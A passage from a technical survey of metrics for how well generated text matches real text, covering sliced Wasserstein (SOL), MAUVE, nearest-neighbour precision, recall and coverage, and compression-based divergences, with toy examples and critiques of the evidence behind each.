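In one dimension, the optimal plan for W₂ is easy to find. It pairs the smallest real value with the smallest generated value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. If the real values are 1, 2 and 5 and the generated values are 2, 3 and 3, the differences are 1, 1 and 2, and the squared W₂ is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.

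The sliced Wasserstein distance uses this shortcut repeatedly. It projects all the vectors onto a random direction, sorts both sets of values, averages the squared differences, and then averages the results over many directions. Unlike the Fréchet distance, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, provided it averages over all possible directions. Under mild conditions, its estimation error shrinks with sample size at a rate that does not depend on the number of dimensions.

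Berthet and colleagues' Monge Inception Distance (MIND) is a sliced distance for images. It reliably separated generated from real images with 5,000 samples, while FID needed more than 10,000. MMD was about as accurate as MIND in their tests with altered images, but at 5,000 samples it needed more than ten times as much memory.

Slicing also shrinks distances, since a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the squared distance between two points in d dimensions. MIND multiplies its result by 3d to compensate, but this scales up the noise by the same factor. If a missing mode differs from the others along only one of 1,280 directions, most random projections will barely show the difference.

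### SOL

Kornhardt and colleagues adapted slicing to text in SOL (sliced optimal transport for language), which represents each text by the cloud of its hidden states. Pooling the states from all the texts into one big cloud would be simpler, but it would discard which states came from the same text. Faltings and colleagues tried this kind of pooling with proteins. Badly refolded structures had only about 6 times the Fréchet distance of natural ones with pooled vectors, compared with about 19 times with one averaged vector per protein.

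SOL keeps the clouds separate and slices twice to reduce each one to a single number:

1. It projects every hidden state onto a random direction and sorts the values within each text. The sorted values form a rising curve, called the quantile function.
2. It draws a random smooth weighting curve and computes the weighted average of each text's quantile function. Each text is now one number.
3. It sorts these numbers within the real and the generated sample and computes the squared W₂ between them.
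4. It averages the results over many random directions and weighting curves, multiplies by the number of features, and takes the square root.

The second slicing separates {1, 3} from {2, 2}, the two small clouds in the section on representations. With constant weights, both give an average of 2, as in mean pooling. With weights of −1 for the lower half and 1 for the upper half, the first cloud gives (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 and the second gives (−2 + 2)/2 = 0.

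The default is 1,024 directions and 1,024 weighting curves (8,192 of each for Dream, the recommended encoder), with 5,000 texts on each side. With GPT-2-large, computing the hidden states took 71 seconds on one graphics card, and computing the distance took about one second.

#### What the theory guarantees

To prove that SOL is a metric, Kornhardt and colleagues first show that two texts x and y with the same cloud are identical if the encoder gives every text a different last state. Each state in a text is the last state of the text up to that point, so all the states within a text differ, and x and y therefore have the same length. The last state of x also appears in the cloud of y, so x is identical to some beginning of y. Since the lengths match, x is y. Extending the proof to collections of texts also requires that the random weighting curves can come arbitrarily close to any curve.

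The theorem concerns two fixed collections. Two samples of real text are different collections, so their SOL is positive, for example about 2.1 for samples of OpenWebText with Dream. A model's score should be compared with this baseline, not with zero.

A second result limits the expected error of the double-sliced distance, before the final scaling, to

√8 R √m₂ / n^¼ + 2R (m₂² / L₁ + m₄ / L₂)^¼

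Here R is the largest possible length of a hidden state, m₂ and m₄ are the average second and fourth powers of the size of the weighting curves, L₁ is the number of directions, and L₂ is the number of weighting curves. The bound assumes that the texts are independent draws. Its exponents don't depend on the number of features, which is a great improvement over n^(−1/d), but halving the first term still takes 16 times as many texts.

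The slow rate occurs even with two equally common modes, the simplest case of mode coverage, so it isn't just a weakness of the proof. Put the modes at −1 and 1 and draw 5,000 samples. The share of each mode is typically off by 0.7 percentage points, and correcting this means moving that probability the full distance between the modes. As a result, the W₂ between the sample and the distribution it was drawn from averages about 0.14. A small loss from one mode would be hard to distinguish from this noise.

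#### Tests on altered text

In one test, Kornhardt and colleagues gradually replaced real texts with copies of a single text. Average within-text entropy stayed at 5.44 nats and generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, while SOL rose sharply.

They also used news articles labelled by topic, with a reference that was half world news and half sport. SOL rose at every step as they removed sport from the second sample, and also as they added business and science articles, so a high value doesn't show whether topics are missing or extra. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) proposes separate measures for the two. A sliced distance between plain averages of the hidden states also rose at every step as they removed sport, so this test gives no reason to prefer full clouds for detecting a missing topic.

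#### Agreement with human rankings

Kornhardt and colleagues tested how well SOL and MAUVE, the cluster-based score, match human judgements from the original MAUVE study. In that study, raters compared texts from eight versions of GPT-2 (four sizes, each with two sampling methods) and chose the more human-like, interesting or sensible one. The researchers turned these choices into rankings and computed each score's rank correlation with them. The table gives the lowest correlation they found after shifting each version's score up or down by one standard deviation. It covers texts of up to 256 tokens, the longest that raters saw.

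| Encoder | Human-like: MAUVE | Human-like: SOL | Interesting: MAUVE | Interesting: SOL | Sensible: MAUVE | Sensible: SOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.643 | 0.762 | 0.833 | 0.929 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.929 | 0.952 | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Dream-7B | 0.905 | 0.976 | 0.690 | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.976 |

SOL did better in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is the "interesting" criterion with the OLMo encoder, although the paper's text claims that SOL did better with every encoder and criterion.

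Some of these differences are tiny. With eight versions, swapping two neighbours in a ranking can change the correlation by 0.024, which is the gap for "human-like" with OLMo. For texts of up to 1,024 tokens, SOL's lead for "human-like" with GPT-2-large was also 0.024, and the two scores tied for "interesting" with Dream.

The original texts were no longer fully available, so Kornhardt and colleagues generated new ones from the same eight versions. The scores and the human judgements therefore describe different samples. The researchers also discarded nearly half of the 3,240 ratings because the raters had answered too quickly.

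## Divergence frontiers and the MAUVE score

Transport distances depend on how far apart texts are. MAUVE, the score that Kornhardt and colleagues compared with SOL, uses distances only to sort texts into clusters. It then compares how often each cluster occurs in the real and generated samples.

The comparison builds on the forward KL divergence, which penalizes missing modes, and the reverse KL divergence, which penalizes unrealistic output. But either can be infinite, and the forward divergence almost always is under top-p sampling.

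### Comparing P and Q with their mixture

The solution is to compare each distribution with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where the weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Djolonga and colleagues proposed this for generative models in 2020, and *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) applied it to text. Every sequence's probability under R is at least λ times its probability under P and at least 1 − λ times its probability under Q, so KL(P||R) can't exceed log (1/λ) and KL(Q||R) can't exceed log (1/(1 − λ)).

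For the toy model that dropped CCC and gave its probability to AAA, equal weights give AAA, BBB and CCC probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under R. The two divergences are

KL(P||R) = 0.5 log (0.5/0.6) + 0.3 log (0.3/0.3) + 0.2 log (0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.047

KL(Q||R) = 0.7 log (0.7/0.6) + 0.3 log (0.3/0.3) + 0 ≈ 0.108

The missing string, CCC, contributes the last term of KL(P||R), which is 0.139. This term is finite because R still gives CCC a nonzero probability. CCC contributes nothing to KL(Q||R) or to the reverse divergence.

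Pillutla and colleagues treat KL(Q||R) as a measure of unrealistic text and KL(P||R) as a measure of lost variety. In this example the first is more than twice the second, although the model never produces unrealistic text. A single point on the curve therefore doesn't show which kind of error the model makes.

Changing λ gives other points:

| λ | Probabilities under R | KL(P\|\|R) | KL(Q\|\|R) |
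|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68, 0.3, 0.02 | 0.307 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.108 |
| 0.9 | 0.52, 0.3, 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.208 |

As λ approaches 0, R approaches Q, and KL(P||R) grows without limit. As λ approaches 1, KL(Q||R) approaches the reverse divergence, 0.24. Researchers call the whole curve a divergence frontier, because no other distribution S is closer than R to both P and Q. This follows from the identity

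λ KL(P||S) + (1 − λ) KL(Q||S) = λ KL(P||R) + (1 − λ) KL(Q||R) + KL(R||S)

The last term is never negative, so S can't improve on R in both divergences at once.

### The algorithm

Nobody can compute these sums over all possible texts, so MAUVE computes them over clusters:

1. Embed every text with a language model, normally GPT-2-large, and keep the last hidden state, which mostly reflects the end of the text.
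2. Reduce the number of dimensions while keeping 90% of the variance, and rescale each vector to length 1.
3. Pool the real and generated vectors and sort them into k clusters, 500 by default. The usual method, k-means, looks for k centres that lie close to the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest one.
4. Count the real and the generated texts in each cluster.
5. Add ½ to every count and turn the counts into frequencies.
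6. Compute KL(P||R) and KL(Q||R) from these frequencies for a grid of values of λ.
7. Replace each divergence D with exp (−cD), where c is usually 5, plot the resulting pairs as a curve, and take the area under it.

The last step turns a divergence of 0 into 1 and an infinite divergence into 0. The area therefore lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 only if the cluster frequencies agree exactly. If each toy string has its own cluster and we use the exact probabilities, the model without CCC scores 0.74.

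*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) added the smoothing in step 5, which the 2021 version lacked, because a cluster can be empty in a small sample even if the model sometimes produces texts that belong in it. However, smoothing also makes a missing mode look like a rare one. If ten generated strings include seven AAA, three BBB and no CCC, smoothing gives CCC a frequency of 0.5/11.5, or 4.3%.

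### Why scores from different settings are not comparable

The constant c only sets the scale, but it changes the score substantially. The toy model scores 0.98 with c = 1, 0.74 with c = 5 and 0.44 with c = 10.

Changing c can change the ranking of two models if their curves cross, although both papers state that it doesn't. The ranking stays the same if one model's curve lies entirely above the other's. For example, a second toy model writes AAA, BBB and CCC with probabilities 0.16, 0.3 and 0.54. It scores slightly higher than the model without CCC when c = 1 (0.982 against 0.981), but lower when c = 10 (0.42 against 0.44).

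The number of clusters affects the score even for a perfect model. With 5,000 texts in each sample and 500 clusters, an average cluster contains ten real and ten generated texts, and chance typically makes the two counts differ by four or five. By a rough calculation without smoothing, these differences lower a perfect model's score to about 0.97, compared with about 0.998 for 100 clusters.

Smoothing also changes the scores. When Pillutla and colleagues applied it to the same texts from GPT-2 medium, the score rose from 0.373 to 0.446. The ranking of the models they tested stayed the same, but comparing a figure from 2021 with one from 2023 could suggest a false improvement.

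### The tests of 2021 and 2023

Both papers tested MAUVE mainly on GPT-2, which was already an old model by 2023. They gave it the first 35 tokens of 5,000 web pages, let it continue each text up to 1,024 tokens, and compared the results with the real pages. They also turned the human comparisons described in the previous section into a rating for each version of the model. These are the 2023 results:

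| GPT-2 size | MAUVE, pure sampling | Human-like rating, pure sampling | MAUVE, top-p | Human-like rating, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.655 | −27.5 | 0.906 | −15.8 |
| Medium | 0.446 | −30.8 | 0.936 | −3.4 |
| Large | 0.878 | −6.9 | 0.952 | 12.6 |
| XL | 0.908 | 9.0 | 0.955 | 15.7 |

MAUVE mostly rises with model size. The exception was between the small and medium models with pure sampling, and there the raters agreed with MAUVE. It also gave very low scores, at most 0.033, to greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and tends to produce repetitive text. Generative perplexity, by contrast, ranked greedy text from the largest model as closer to real text than text from pure sampling.

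MAUVE scores also fell as the maximum text length increased. The researchers expected this because GPT-2 tends to become less coherent in longer texts. Longer texts scored better on a Fréchet distance, however.

In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.952 between MAUVE and the human-like ratings. In 2023 they reported 0.857, after adding smoothing and switching to the lowest correlation within one standard deviation of the scores. Generative perplexity reached 0.810. MAUVE's lead of 0.047 over it is equivalent to swapping two pairs of neighbours in the ranking.

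MAUVE also gives little indication of how far the best model still is from real text. Raters gave real text 47.3 and the best model 15.7, but the best model's MAUVE score of 0.955 is already close to the about 0.97 that a perfect model would get.

### Estimation error

Pillutla and colleagues proved error bounds for a close relative of MAUVE, the frontier integral, which averages the divergences over all values of λ and never exceeds 1. With n texts in each sample and k clusters, the expected error is at most a constant times

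(√(k/n) + k/n) log n + 1/k

The first part is the counting error, which grows with the number of clusters, k, because each cluster contains fewer texts. The second part, 1/k, is the error from treating all texts in a cluster as the same. The two parts balance when k is on the order of n^(1/3), which is about 17 for 5,000 texts, far below the default of 500.

With 500 clusters and 5,000 texts, the first part of the bound is 3.5 before multiplying by the constant, so the bound guarantees nothing at the usual settings. It can be too pessimistic, though. A tighter version has been proved for data in which a few clusters contain most of the texts, and this partly justifies a larger k.

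A bigger problem is that the 1/k term assumes an ideal clustering, which groups texts by the ratio of their probabilities under P and Q. Such a clustering would put all the texts that the model can't produce into clusters of their own. But k-means groups texts by the similarity of their vectors and doesn't use these ratios.

Too few clusters make P and Q look closer than they are, while too many leave clusters with texts from only one sample and make every model look bad. In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 100 to 5,000 and found that the ranking of their models hardly changed. But those models were very different, so the test is weaker evidence about similar ones.

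In October 2026, Kornhardt and colleagues tested the score on one diffusion model and one data set, varying the number of texts and clusters. With the common choice of one cluster for every ten texts, the score was still changing at 5,000 texts. Repeating the calculation with new random seeds doesn't reveal this problem, because all the runs share any bias the settings cause. In the 2023 tests, repeated runs at fixed settings usually differed by less than 0.01.

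### What the clusters capture

*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* examines why MAUVE agrees with human raters. The forward divergence between two text distributions splits exactly into two parts:

KL(P||Q) = KL between the cluster frequencies + average KL within the clusters

MAUVE's clustering discards the second part, and the study found that this part can be large. When the study estimated the probabilities of GPT-2's texts from cluster frequencies, the estimates correlated negatively with the probabilities that GPT-2 itself assigns. Simple models based on five-word sequences, fitted to the same small samples, did much better.

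Yet every divergence they tried agreed better with human raters when computed from clusters than from the five-word models. The frontier added little, since the reverse KL divergence between clusters did slightly better than the area under MAUVE's frontier. Pillutla and colleagues later found much the same, as even the total variation distance on their clusters ranked the models exactly as MAUVE did.

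The two teams disagree about the clustering. Pillutla and colleagues replaced it with nearest-neighbour counts or a trained classifier, and the rankings barely changed, so they credit the embedding. Even averages of GloVe vectors, which give each word a fixed vector regardless of context, correlated well with ratings of how human-like the text was (0.928). String kernels did badly (0.5 at best), but those tests used only 200 to 800 texts. The GloVe result also shows that a measure can correlate well with human ratings while ignoring word order, since a model that shuffled the words within each text would get the same score.

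For mode coverage, it matters whether the clusters match the modes. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* labelled each cluster with its most common category and used these labels to classify new texts. Clusters formed from general web pages, as in a normal MAUVE evaluation, predicted with reasonable accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, but not a text's author or topic. The author and topic predictions improved when the clusters were formed from the texts with those labels.

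GPT-2's vectors therefore contain information about topics, but the clusters don't necessarily reflect it. The test may understate how well MAUVE tracks topics within one collection, because newsgroup posts can resemble each other more than they resemble the web pages used to form the clusters.

The researchers also altered real texts and compared them with other real texts. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed the divergences, and the altered texts still scored better than GPT-2 XL's. Cutting the texts to a third of their length had a larger effect. A harmless difference in length could therefore hurt a model's score more than a failure to write grammatical English.

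### MAUVE as evidence of coverage

MAUVE gives the same value if P and Q are swapped. Suppose the real data contained only AAA and BBB, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a model wrote AAA, BBB and CCC with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A fifth of the model's output would be CCC, which never occurs in the data. It would score 0.74, the same as the model that never writes CCC when CCC makes up a fifth of the data.

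The same trade-off appears with real models. Top-p sampling makes some real texts impossible to generate, but it raised the score of every GPT-2 model. In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues plotted the full curves for Grover, a news model. Top-p sampling produced unrealistic text slightly less often but covered real text less well, a trade-off that can't be seen from the area under the curve alone.

There is some evidence that MAUVE responds to lost variety. Pillutla and colleagues discuss contrastive search, which chooses each token deterministically from a short list of candidates. In an earlier study, raters preferred its texts to those from top-p sampling, but its MAUVE score was lower. Pillutla and colleagues plausibly attribute the lower score to a loss of variety. This explanation depends on the human ratings, because a low score alone could just as well have resulted from poor quality.

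Like any map that merges texts, clustering can also hide a mode. The toy model without CCC scores a perfect 1 if AAA and CCC share a cluster, and 0.97 if BBB and CCC do. In a sample of 5,000 real texts, a mode that makes up 0.1% of the data has about five texts, while an average cluster has ten. K-means will probably cluster those five with other texts unless they lie far from all others.

The GPT-2 tests can't establish how well MAUVE detects missing topics, because every generated text began with the opening of a real page. A model that never starts a recipe on its own would still have continued the recipes it was given. The results for model size and decoding therefore mostly reflect how well the models continue a text.

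An evaluator can learn more about coverage from the cluster counts than from the score. The MAUVE software returns the cluster frequencies for both real and generated texts, so an evaluator can easily find clusters with many real texts and few generated ones, and read the texts in them. Some of these clusters will arise by chance. If P and Q were identical, a cluster of ten texts would have about a one in a thousand chance of containing only real ones, so there would be a roughly even chance that none of 500 such clusters contained only real texts.

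### Recommendations for use

Pillutla and colleagues recommend using MAUVE only to compare models, not as an absolute measure. They advise using at least 1,000 texts per sample, each at least 256 and preferably 512 tokens long. Their own experiments used 5,000 texts per sample and repeated each measurement five times. They report that small samples usually make the score too high, and smoothing may be part of the reason. With 1,000 texts and 500 clusters, the half counts added to the clusters make up a fifth of the total count and pull both distributions towards equal frequencies.

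MAUVE's developers also ask researchers to report the standard deviation over several runs, and to use more texts or more runs when models' scores are close. In their results, the two largest GPT-2 models with top-p sampling scored 0.952 and 0.955, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.004, so the difference is too small to rank them. They advise against using MAUVE for tasks such as translation, where a correct answer matters more than matching the variety of human text.

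## Separate measures of quality and coverage

MAUVE, total variation and MMD don't change when P and Q are swapped, so a poor score on one of them doesn't show whether the output contains bad texts or lacks good ones. Researchers have therefore proposed pairs of measures, one for quality and one for coverage.

### Precision and recall

The oldest pair borrows its names from information retrieval. Precision is the probability that a generated sequence could occur in the data, and recall is the probability that a real sequence could come from the model:

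precision = Q(support of P)  recall = P(support of Q)

The support of a distribution is the set of sequences to which it gives positive probability. The toy model that dropped CCC has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8. If we swap the data and the model, precision is 0.8 and recall is 1, so precision and recall together distinguish two cases that get the same MAUVE score.

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* points out that these exact definitions ignore how probability is divided within the support. If the model gave CCC a probability of one in a million, its recall would be 1. An ordinary language model with pure sampling gives every string some probability, so its exact recall is always 1. In practice, evaluators estimate recall from samples, and these estimates respond to under-weighted modes because text that the model rarely generates seldom appears in a sample.

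### Balls around texts

Evaluators approximate the supports with balls around the sampled texts, in the space of some representation. The ball of a real text extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real texts, and the ball of a generated text extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other generated texts. Four measures use these balls:

- Precision is the share of generated texts that lie in at least one real ball.
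- Density is the average number of real balls that a generated text lies in, divided by k.
- Recall is the share of real texts that lie in at least one generated ball.
- Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated text.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues introduced these versions of precision and recall for images in 2019. Naeem, Oh and colleagues added density and coverage in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), because precision and recall were sensitive to outliers and didn't show a match when two distributions were identical.

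Suppose a representation turns each text into one number. The real sample has three football reports at 0, 1 and 2, and three recipes at 10, 11 and 12. With k = 1, the ball around each real text has a radius of 1. A model writes six football reports, at 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 1.6, 2.2 and 2.6, and no recipes. In a second version of the model's sample, a nonsense text at 7 replaces the report at 2.6.

| Measure | Six football reports | Five reports and the nonsense |
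|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.83 |
| Density | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Coverage | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first sample, all four measures give reasonable values. Density exceeds 1 because most of the reports lie where two real balls overlap. In the second sample, the nonsense text is 4.8 away from the nearest generated text, so its ball runs from 2.2 to 11.8 and contains two of the recipes. This one bad text raises recall from 0.50 to 0.83, although the model still doesn't write recipes. Coverage stays at 0.50 because it uses only the balls around real texts.

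Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, found a related failure with medical images. As they dropped more modes, recall rose at all twelve layers of their encoder, while coverage fell. Dropping modes left fewer generated images, and they attribute the rise in recall to the radii calculated from this smaller set.

Outliers in the real data can inflate precision. If the recipe at 12 were at 30 instead, its ball would run from 11 to 49, and any nonsense in that range would count as realistic. Density reduces this inflation when k is larger, because a generated text that lies in only one real ball adds 1/k to the count rather than 1.

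### The choice of k

Coverage also depends heavily on k. A real text's ball contains no generated text only if the k texts nearest to it, out of all the other real and generated texts, are all real. If P and Q are identical and the samples are equally large, this happens with probability about 1/2^k. A perfect model therefore has an expected coverage of about 0.5 with k = 1 and about 0.97 with k = 5. In the example above, the model without recipes scored 0.50 with k = 1, close to what a perfect model would score.

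A larger k fixes this but creates the opposite problem. With k = 3, each recipe's third-nearest neighbour is a football report, so the recipes' balls extend down to 2 and contain the generated reports at 2.2 and 2.6. Coverage is then 1 even though the model writes no recipes. This can happen whenever a mode has no more than k texts in the real sample. With 5,000 real texts, k = 5 may already be too large for a mode that makes up 0.1% of the data.

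### Räisä's sanity checks

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that every measure of this kind is flawed. They collected failures reported in earlier papers, added some of their own, and turned them into simple tests on artificial data, such as bell curves and points on spheres. They applied 30 pass-or-fail criteria to each of six pairs of measures. Density met the most criteria, with 18, while coverage met 13, precision 11 and recall 9.

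Three of the checks bear directly on missing modes:

- The data have ten modes, and the model loses nine of them. Recall and coverage both responded properly when the modes disappeared one at a time. When all nine faded together, coverage still did, but recall did not.
- The model starts with too few modes, adds the missing ones, and then invents modes that the data lack. Here recall behaved properly and coverage did not.
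- One wide mode replaces two narrow ones. None of the six coverage-type measures met the basic criterion for this check.

Every measure also failed when P and Q differed greatly in one dimension but matched in many others, because the matching dimensions mask the difference. This could easily happen with text embeddings, which often have a thousand or more dimensions.

Density has no reliable upper limit either. It is about 1 for identical distributions, but in some high-dimensional checks it reached about 200 for mismatched distributions. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these measures can show whether a model is good in absolute terms, and they advise evaluators to check how the scores change with data set size.

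One objection is that real data look nothing like the data in these tests. The paper's answer is that a measure that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. That seems a good reason for caution, but a score of 13 out of 30 is weak evidence about text in particular, because some of the criteria concern tables of numbers, such as whether a measure detects that values have been rounded to integers.

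### Three repairs

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) changes density and coverage so that single points have less influence. Clipped density limits the radii of the balls around real samples to reduce the effect of outliers, then divides the result by the score of the real data. Clipped coverage includes a calibration step to make its values easier to interpret. The evaluations on real data use the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

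Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, trace many of the failures to hubness, a property of high-dimensional spaces in which a few points, the hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while many points are among the nearest neighbours of none. Hubs arise in a bell curve in many dimensions because two random points lie in almost perpendicular directions from the centre. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre, so a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is also closer to all the other points. A generated hub can make many real texts look covered, and a larger sample doesn't fix this.

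Their correction builds on an older method from image search, which rescales the distances:

new distance between x and y = d(x, y) × μ̄ / √(μ_x μ_y)

Here μ_x is the average distance from x to its nearest neighbours, and μ̄ is the average of these values over all points. Hubs tend to have close neighbours, so their μ is small and the formula pushes them away from other points. The method repeats this until all points have the same μ. Salvy and colleagues extended it to generated samples so that the correction to each one depends only on the real data. In one test, the real and generated points lay on separate spheres with no overlap, so every measure should have been 0. In high dimensions, none of the standard measures was 0, but they all stayed at 0 with the correction. Their example encoders are for images and sound, and it isn't clear how badly hubness distorts scores for text.

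*CADMA* (2026) deals with a different weakness, that one generated text can cover many real ones. With the same real texts as before but k = 2, suppose a model writes one football report at 1 and five recipes between 10.8 and 11.2. The one report lies in the balls of all three real reports, so coverage is 1, even though football reports make up half of the real data and only a sixth of the output.

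CADMA pairs real texts with generated ones that lie in their balls, uses each text at most once, and makes as many pairs as possible. (It also caps each radius at the average radius, which doesn't change this example.) The lone football report can be paired with only one real report, and three of the recipes with the three real ones. That gives four pairs for six real texts, so the new coverage score is 0.67. The method reports two further numbers:

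- The "mode dropping" score is the share of real texts that are covered but have no partner, here 2/6.
- The "mode collapse" score is the number of generated texts that lie in some real ball but have no partner, divided by the number of real texts, here also 2/6.

The name "mode dropping" is misleading, because the score measures under-weighting. If the model wrote six football reports like the real ones and no recipes, the "mode dropping" score would be 0, because the recipes would not be covered at all. The omission would instead lower the coverage score to 0.5 and raise the "mode collapse" score to 3/6.

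*CADMA* compares nine measures on artificial data with seven modes and on CIFAR-10 images, where the right answer is known. The average error was 0.027 for CADMA, 0.035 for clipped coverage, 0.209 for ordinary coverage and 0.213 for recall. Clipped coverage was slightly better than CADMA in one of the four tests. These tests, too, used only artificial points and images.

### Splitting a transport distance in two

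*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, by Wang, Manole, Bunea and Thickstun, splits the Wasserstein distance W₁ into a part for quality and a part for coverage. The method was designed for text from the start.

Let N be the average distance from a generated text to the nearest real text. N can't be larger than W₁, because a transport plan has to give every real text its proper share of the probability, while N lets each generated text go to whichever real text is closest. Let κ be the average distance between two random real texts, which sets the scale. Then

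fidelity = exp (−N/κ)  diversity = exp (−(W₁ − N)/κ)

Both lie between 0 and 1, and their product is exp (−W₁/κ), so together they account for the whole distance.

For the toy strings, we again count the positions where two strings differ. Two random real strings differ with probability 0.62, and when they do, they differ in all three positions, so κ = 3 × 0.62 = 1.86. The model without CCC produces only strings that occur in the data, so N = 0. Its W₁ is 0.6.

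| Data | Model | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA 0.5, BBB 0.3, CCC 0.2 | AAA 0.7, BBB 0.3 | 1 | 0.72 |
| AAA 0.7, BBB 0.3 | AAA 0.5, BBB 0.3, CCC 0.2 | 0.62 | 1 |
| AAA 0.5, BBB 0.3, CCC 0.2 | AAA 0.5, BBB 0.3, DDD 0.2 | 0.72 | 1 |

The first two rows show the split working as intended. In the third row, the model has replaced CCC with DDD, a string that never occurs in the data. It misses a fifth of the data, like the model in the first row, but its diversity score is 1. This is because DDD is as far from CCC as from any other real string, so the whole transport cost counts as a lack of fidelity. A high diversity score is therefore good evidence of coverage only if fidelity is also high.

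#### Topics

In practice, the method can first summarise each collection by a limited number of clusters. To test this, the researchers assembled ten collections of ten topics each from scientific papers and Wikipedia articles with topic labels. Half the texts on every topic served as the reference. They built ten test sets per collection from the other half, the first with one topic, the second with two, and so on.

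Diversity rose with the number of topics in all ten collections, by 0.013 to 0.025 per added topic. Fidelity mostly stayed flat, as it should when every test text is on a topic from the reference. In a separate test that replaced reference topics with unrelated ones, fidelity fell by a little under 0.01 per topic replaced.

The rise in diversity is encouraging, but part of it may have come from size, because the test sets with more topics also contained more texts, and the number of clusters could change with them. Nearest-neighbour precision and recall gave similar results on the Wikipedia collections, so the experiment is no reason to prefer the transport version.

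#### Mathematics problems

A second experiment tested whether diversity matters for training. GSM8K is a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, with about 7,400 for training. The researchers made seven data sets of similar size by picking between 0.1% and 10% of these problems as seeds and having GPT-4.1 write many variations on each one. At 0.1%, each seed had 999 variations. They compared each set with a synthetic reference that had one variation of every original problem, then used each set to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B.

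Across the seven sets, diversity correlated almost perfectly with the trained model's accuracy on the real test problems (r = 0.973). The correlation for fidelity was −0.670, which was not statistically significant. The embeddings of these problems formed no visible clusters, so the researchers skipped the clustering step and compared the texts directly. The measure still worked, which is a point in its favour because many kinds of variety don't form distinct clusters.

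The correlation between diversity and accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the seven sets differ mainly in the number of seeds, which affects both. Any measure that rises steadily with the number of seeds would have correlated well with accuracy. Testing sets that lack variety for different reasons would be more informative.

### Jeffreys coding divergence

All the measures so far depend on an encoder, or at least on a distance between texts. Franca and Tong's compression method, Jeffreys coding divergence, uses neither. It estimates the forward and reverse KL divergences separately.

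It relies on the link between probability and compression. The best code for a distribution spends −log₂ q(x) bits on a text of probability q(x), so a coder fitted to the wrong distribution wastes bits. They fit one coder, q_P, to 512 real texts and another, q_Q, to 512 generated texts. Then they compress 512 further texts from each source with both coders:

coverage gap = Σ log₂ (q_P(x)/q_Q(x)) / number of bytes, over the new real texts

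fidelity gap = Σ log₂ (q_Q(x)/q_P(x)) / number of bytes, over the new generated texts

The divergence is the average of the two gaps. If real texts contain things the model never writes, the coder fitted to generated text compresses those texts badly and the coverage gap grows.

The coders predict each bit of a text from up to 20 preceding bits. They blend the statistics for all context lengths from 0 to 20 and add ½ to every count so that nothing gets a probability of zero. Franca and Tong freeze the coders before the comparison. Otherwise a coder would adapt to the new texts as it compressed them, and the gaps would shrink.

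Adding ½ keeps the coverage gap finite when a mode is missing, but it also makes the gap depend on the sample size. The table shows this for a simplified coder that treats each toy string as a single symbol. It lists the gaps, in bits per string, for the model without CCC when the samples match the true proportions exactly.

| Strings used to fit each coder | Coverage gap | Fidelity gap |
|---|---|---|
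| 10 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.49 | 0.34 |

With ten strings, the fidelity gap is larger than the coverage gap, which wrongly suggests that the main problem is unrealistic output. With a thousand strings, the coverage gap is correctly the larger one. The real coders have up to a million 20-bit contexts to learn from only 512 texts, so many of those contexts never appear in the texts.

On OpenWebText, the diffusion model Plaid had nearly equal gaps, 0.085 bits per byte for coverage and 0.075 for fidelity. ELF-M had a coverage gap of 0.181 and a fidelity gap of only 0.050. Franca and Tong call this imbalance a characteristic sign of mode dropping. But with so little context, the coders can directly detect only a lack of variety in letter combinations and, to some extent, in vocabulary. ELF-M may well cover some topics poorly too, but its coverage gap is only indirect evidence of that.

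The method easily detects two of the samplers that need no training. The coverage gap was 5.94 for Periodic-400, which always outputs the same word list, and 7.85 for Top-64, which draws common tokens at random. No trained model had a gap above 0.48.

### How much human writing chat models cover

In 2024, Le Bronnec and colleagues applied nearest-neighbour precision and recall to language models in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*. They compared generated texts with WebText, a collection of web pages. Models fine-tuned for chat with instructions and human feedback had higher precision than the untuned models but lower recall, so fine-tuning had improved the quality of the texts but reduced their diversity.

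Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, asked a more concrete question: given 2,000 responses from people and 2,000 from a model to the same task, how much of a further 2,000 human responses does each set reach? They used three tasks:

- naming a use for a rope
- listing ten words that are as different from each other as possible (with 500 responses per side)
- writing a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words

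Their coverage score is the share of human responses that have a model response within a fixed distance, set to the median distance from a human response to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. A second score, the in-boundary rate, is the share of model responses within that distance of some human response, so it works like precision.

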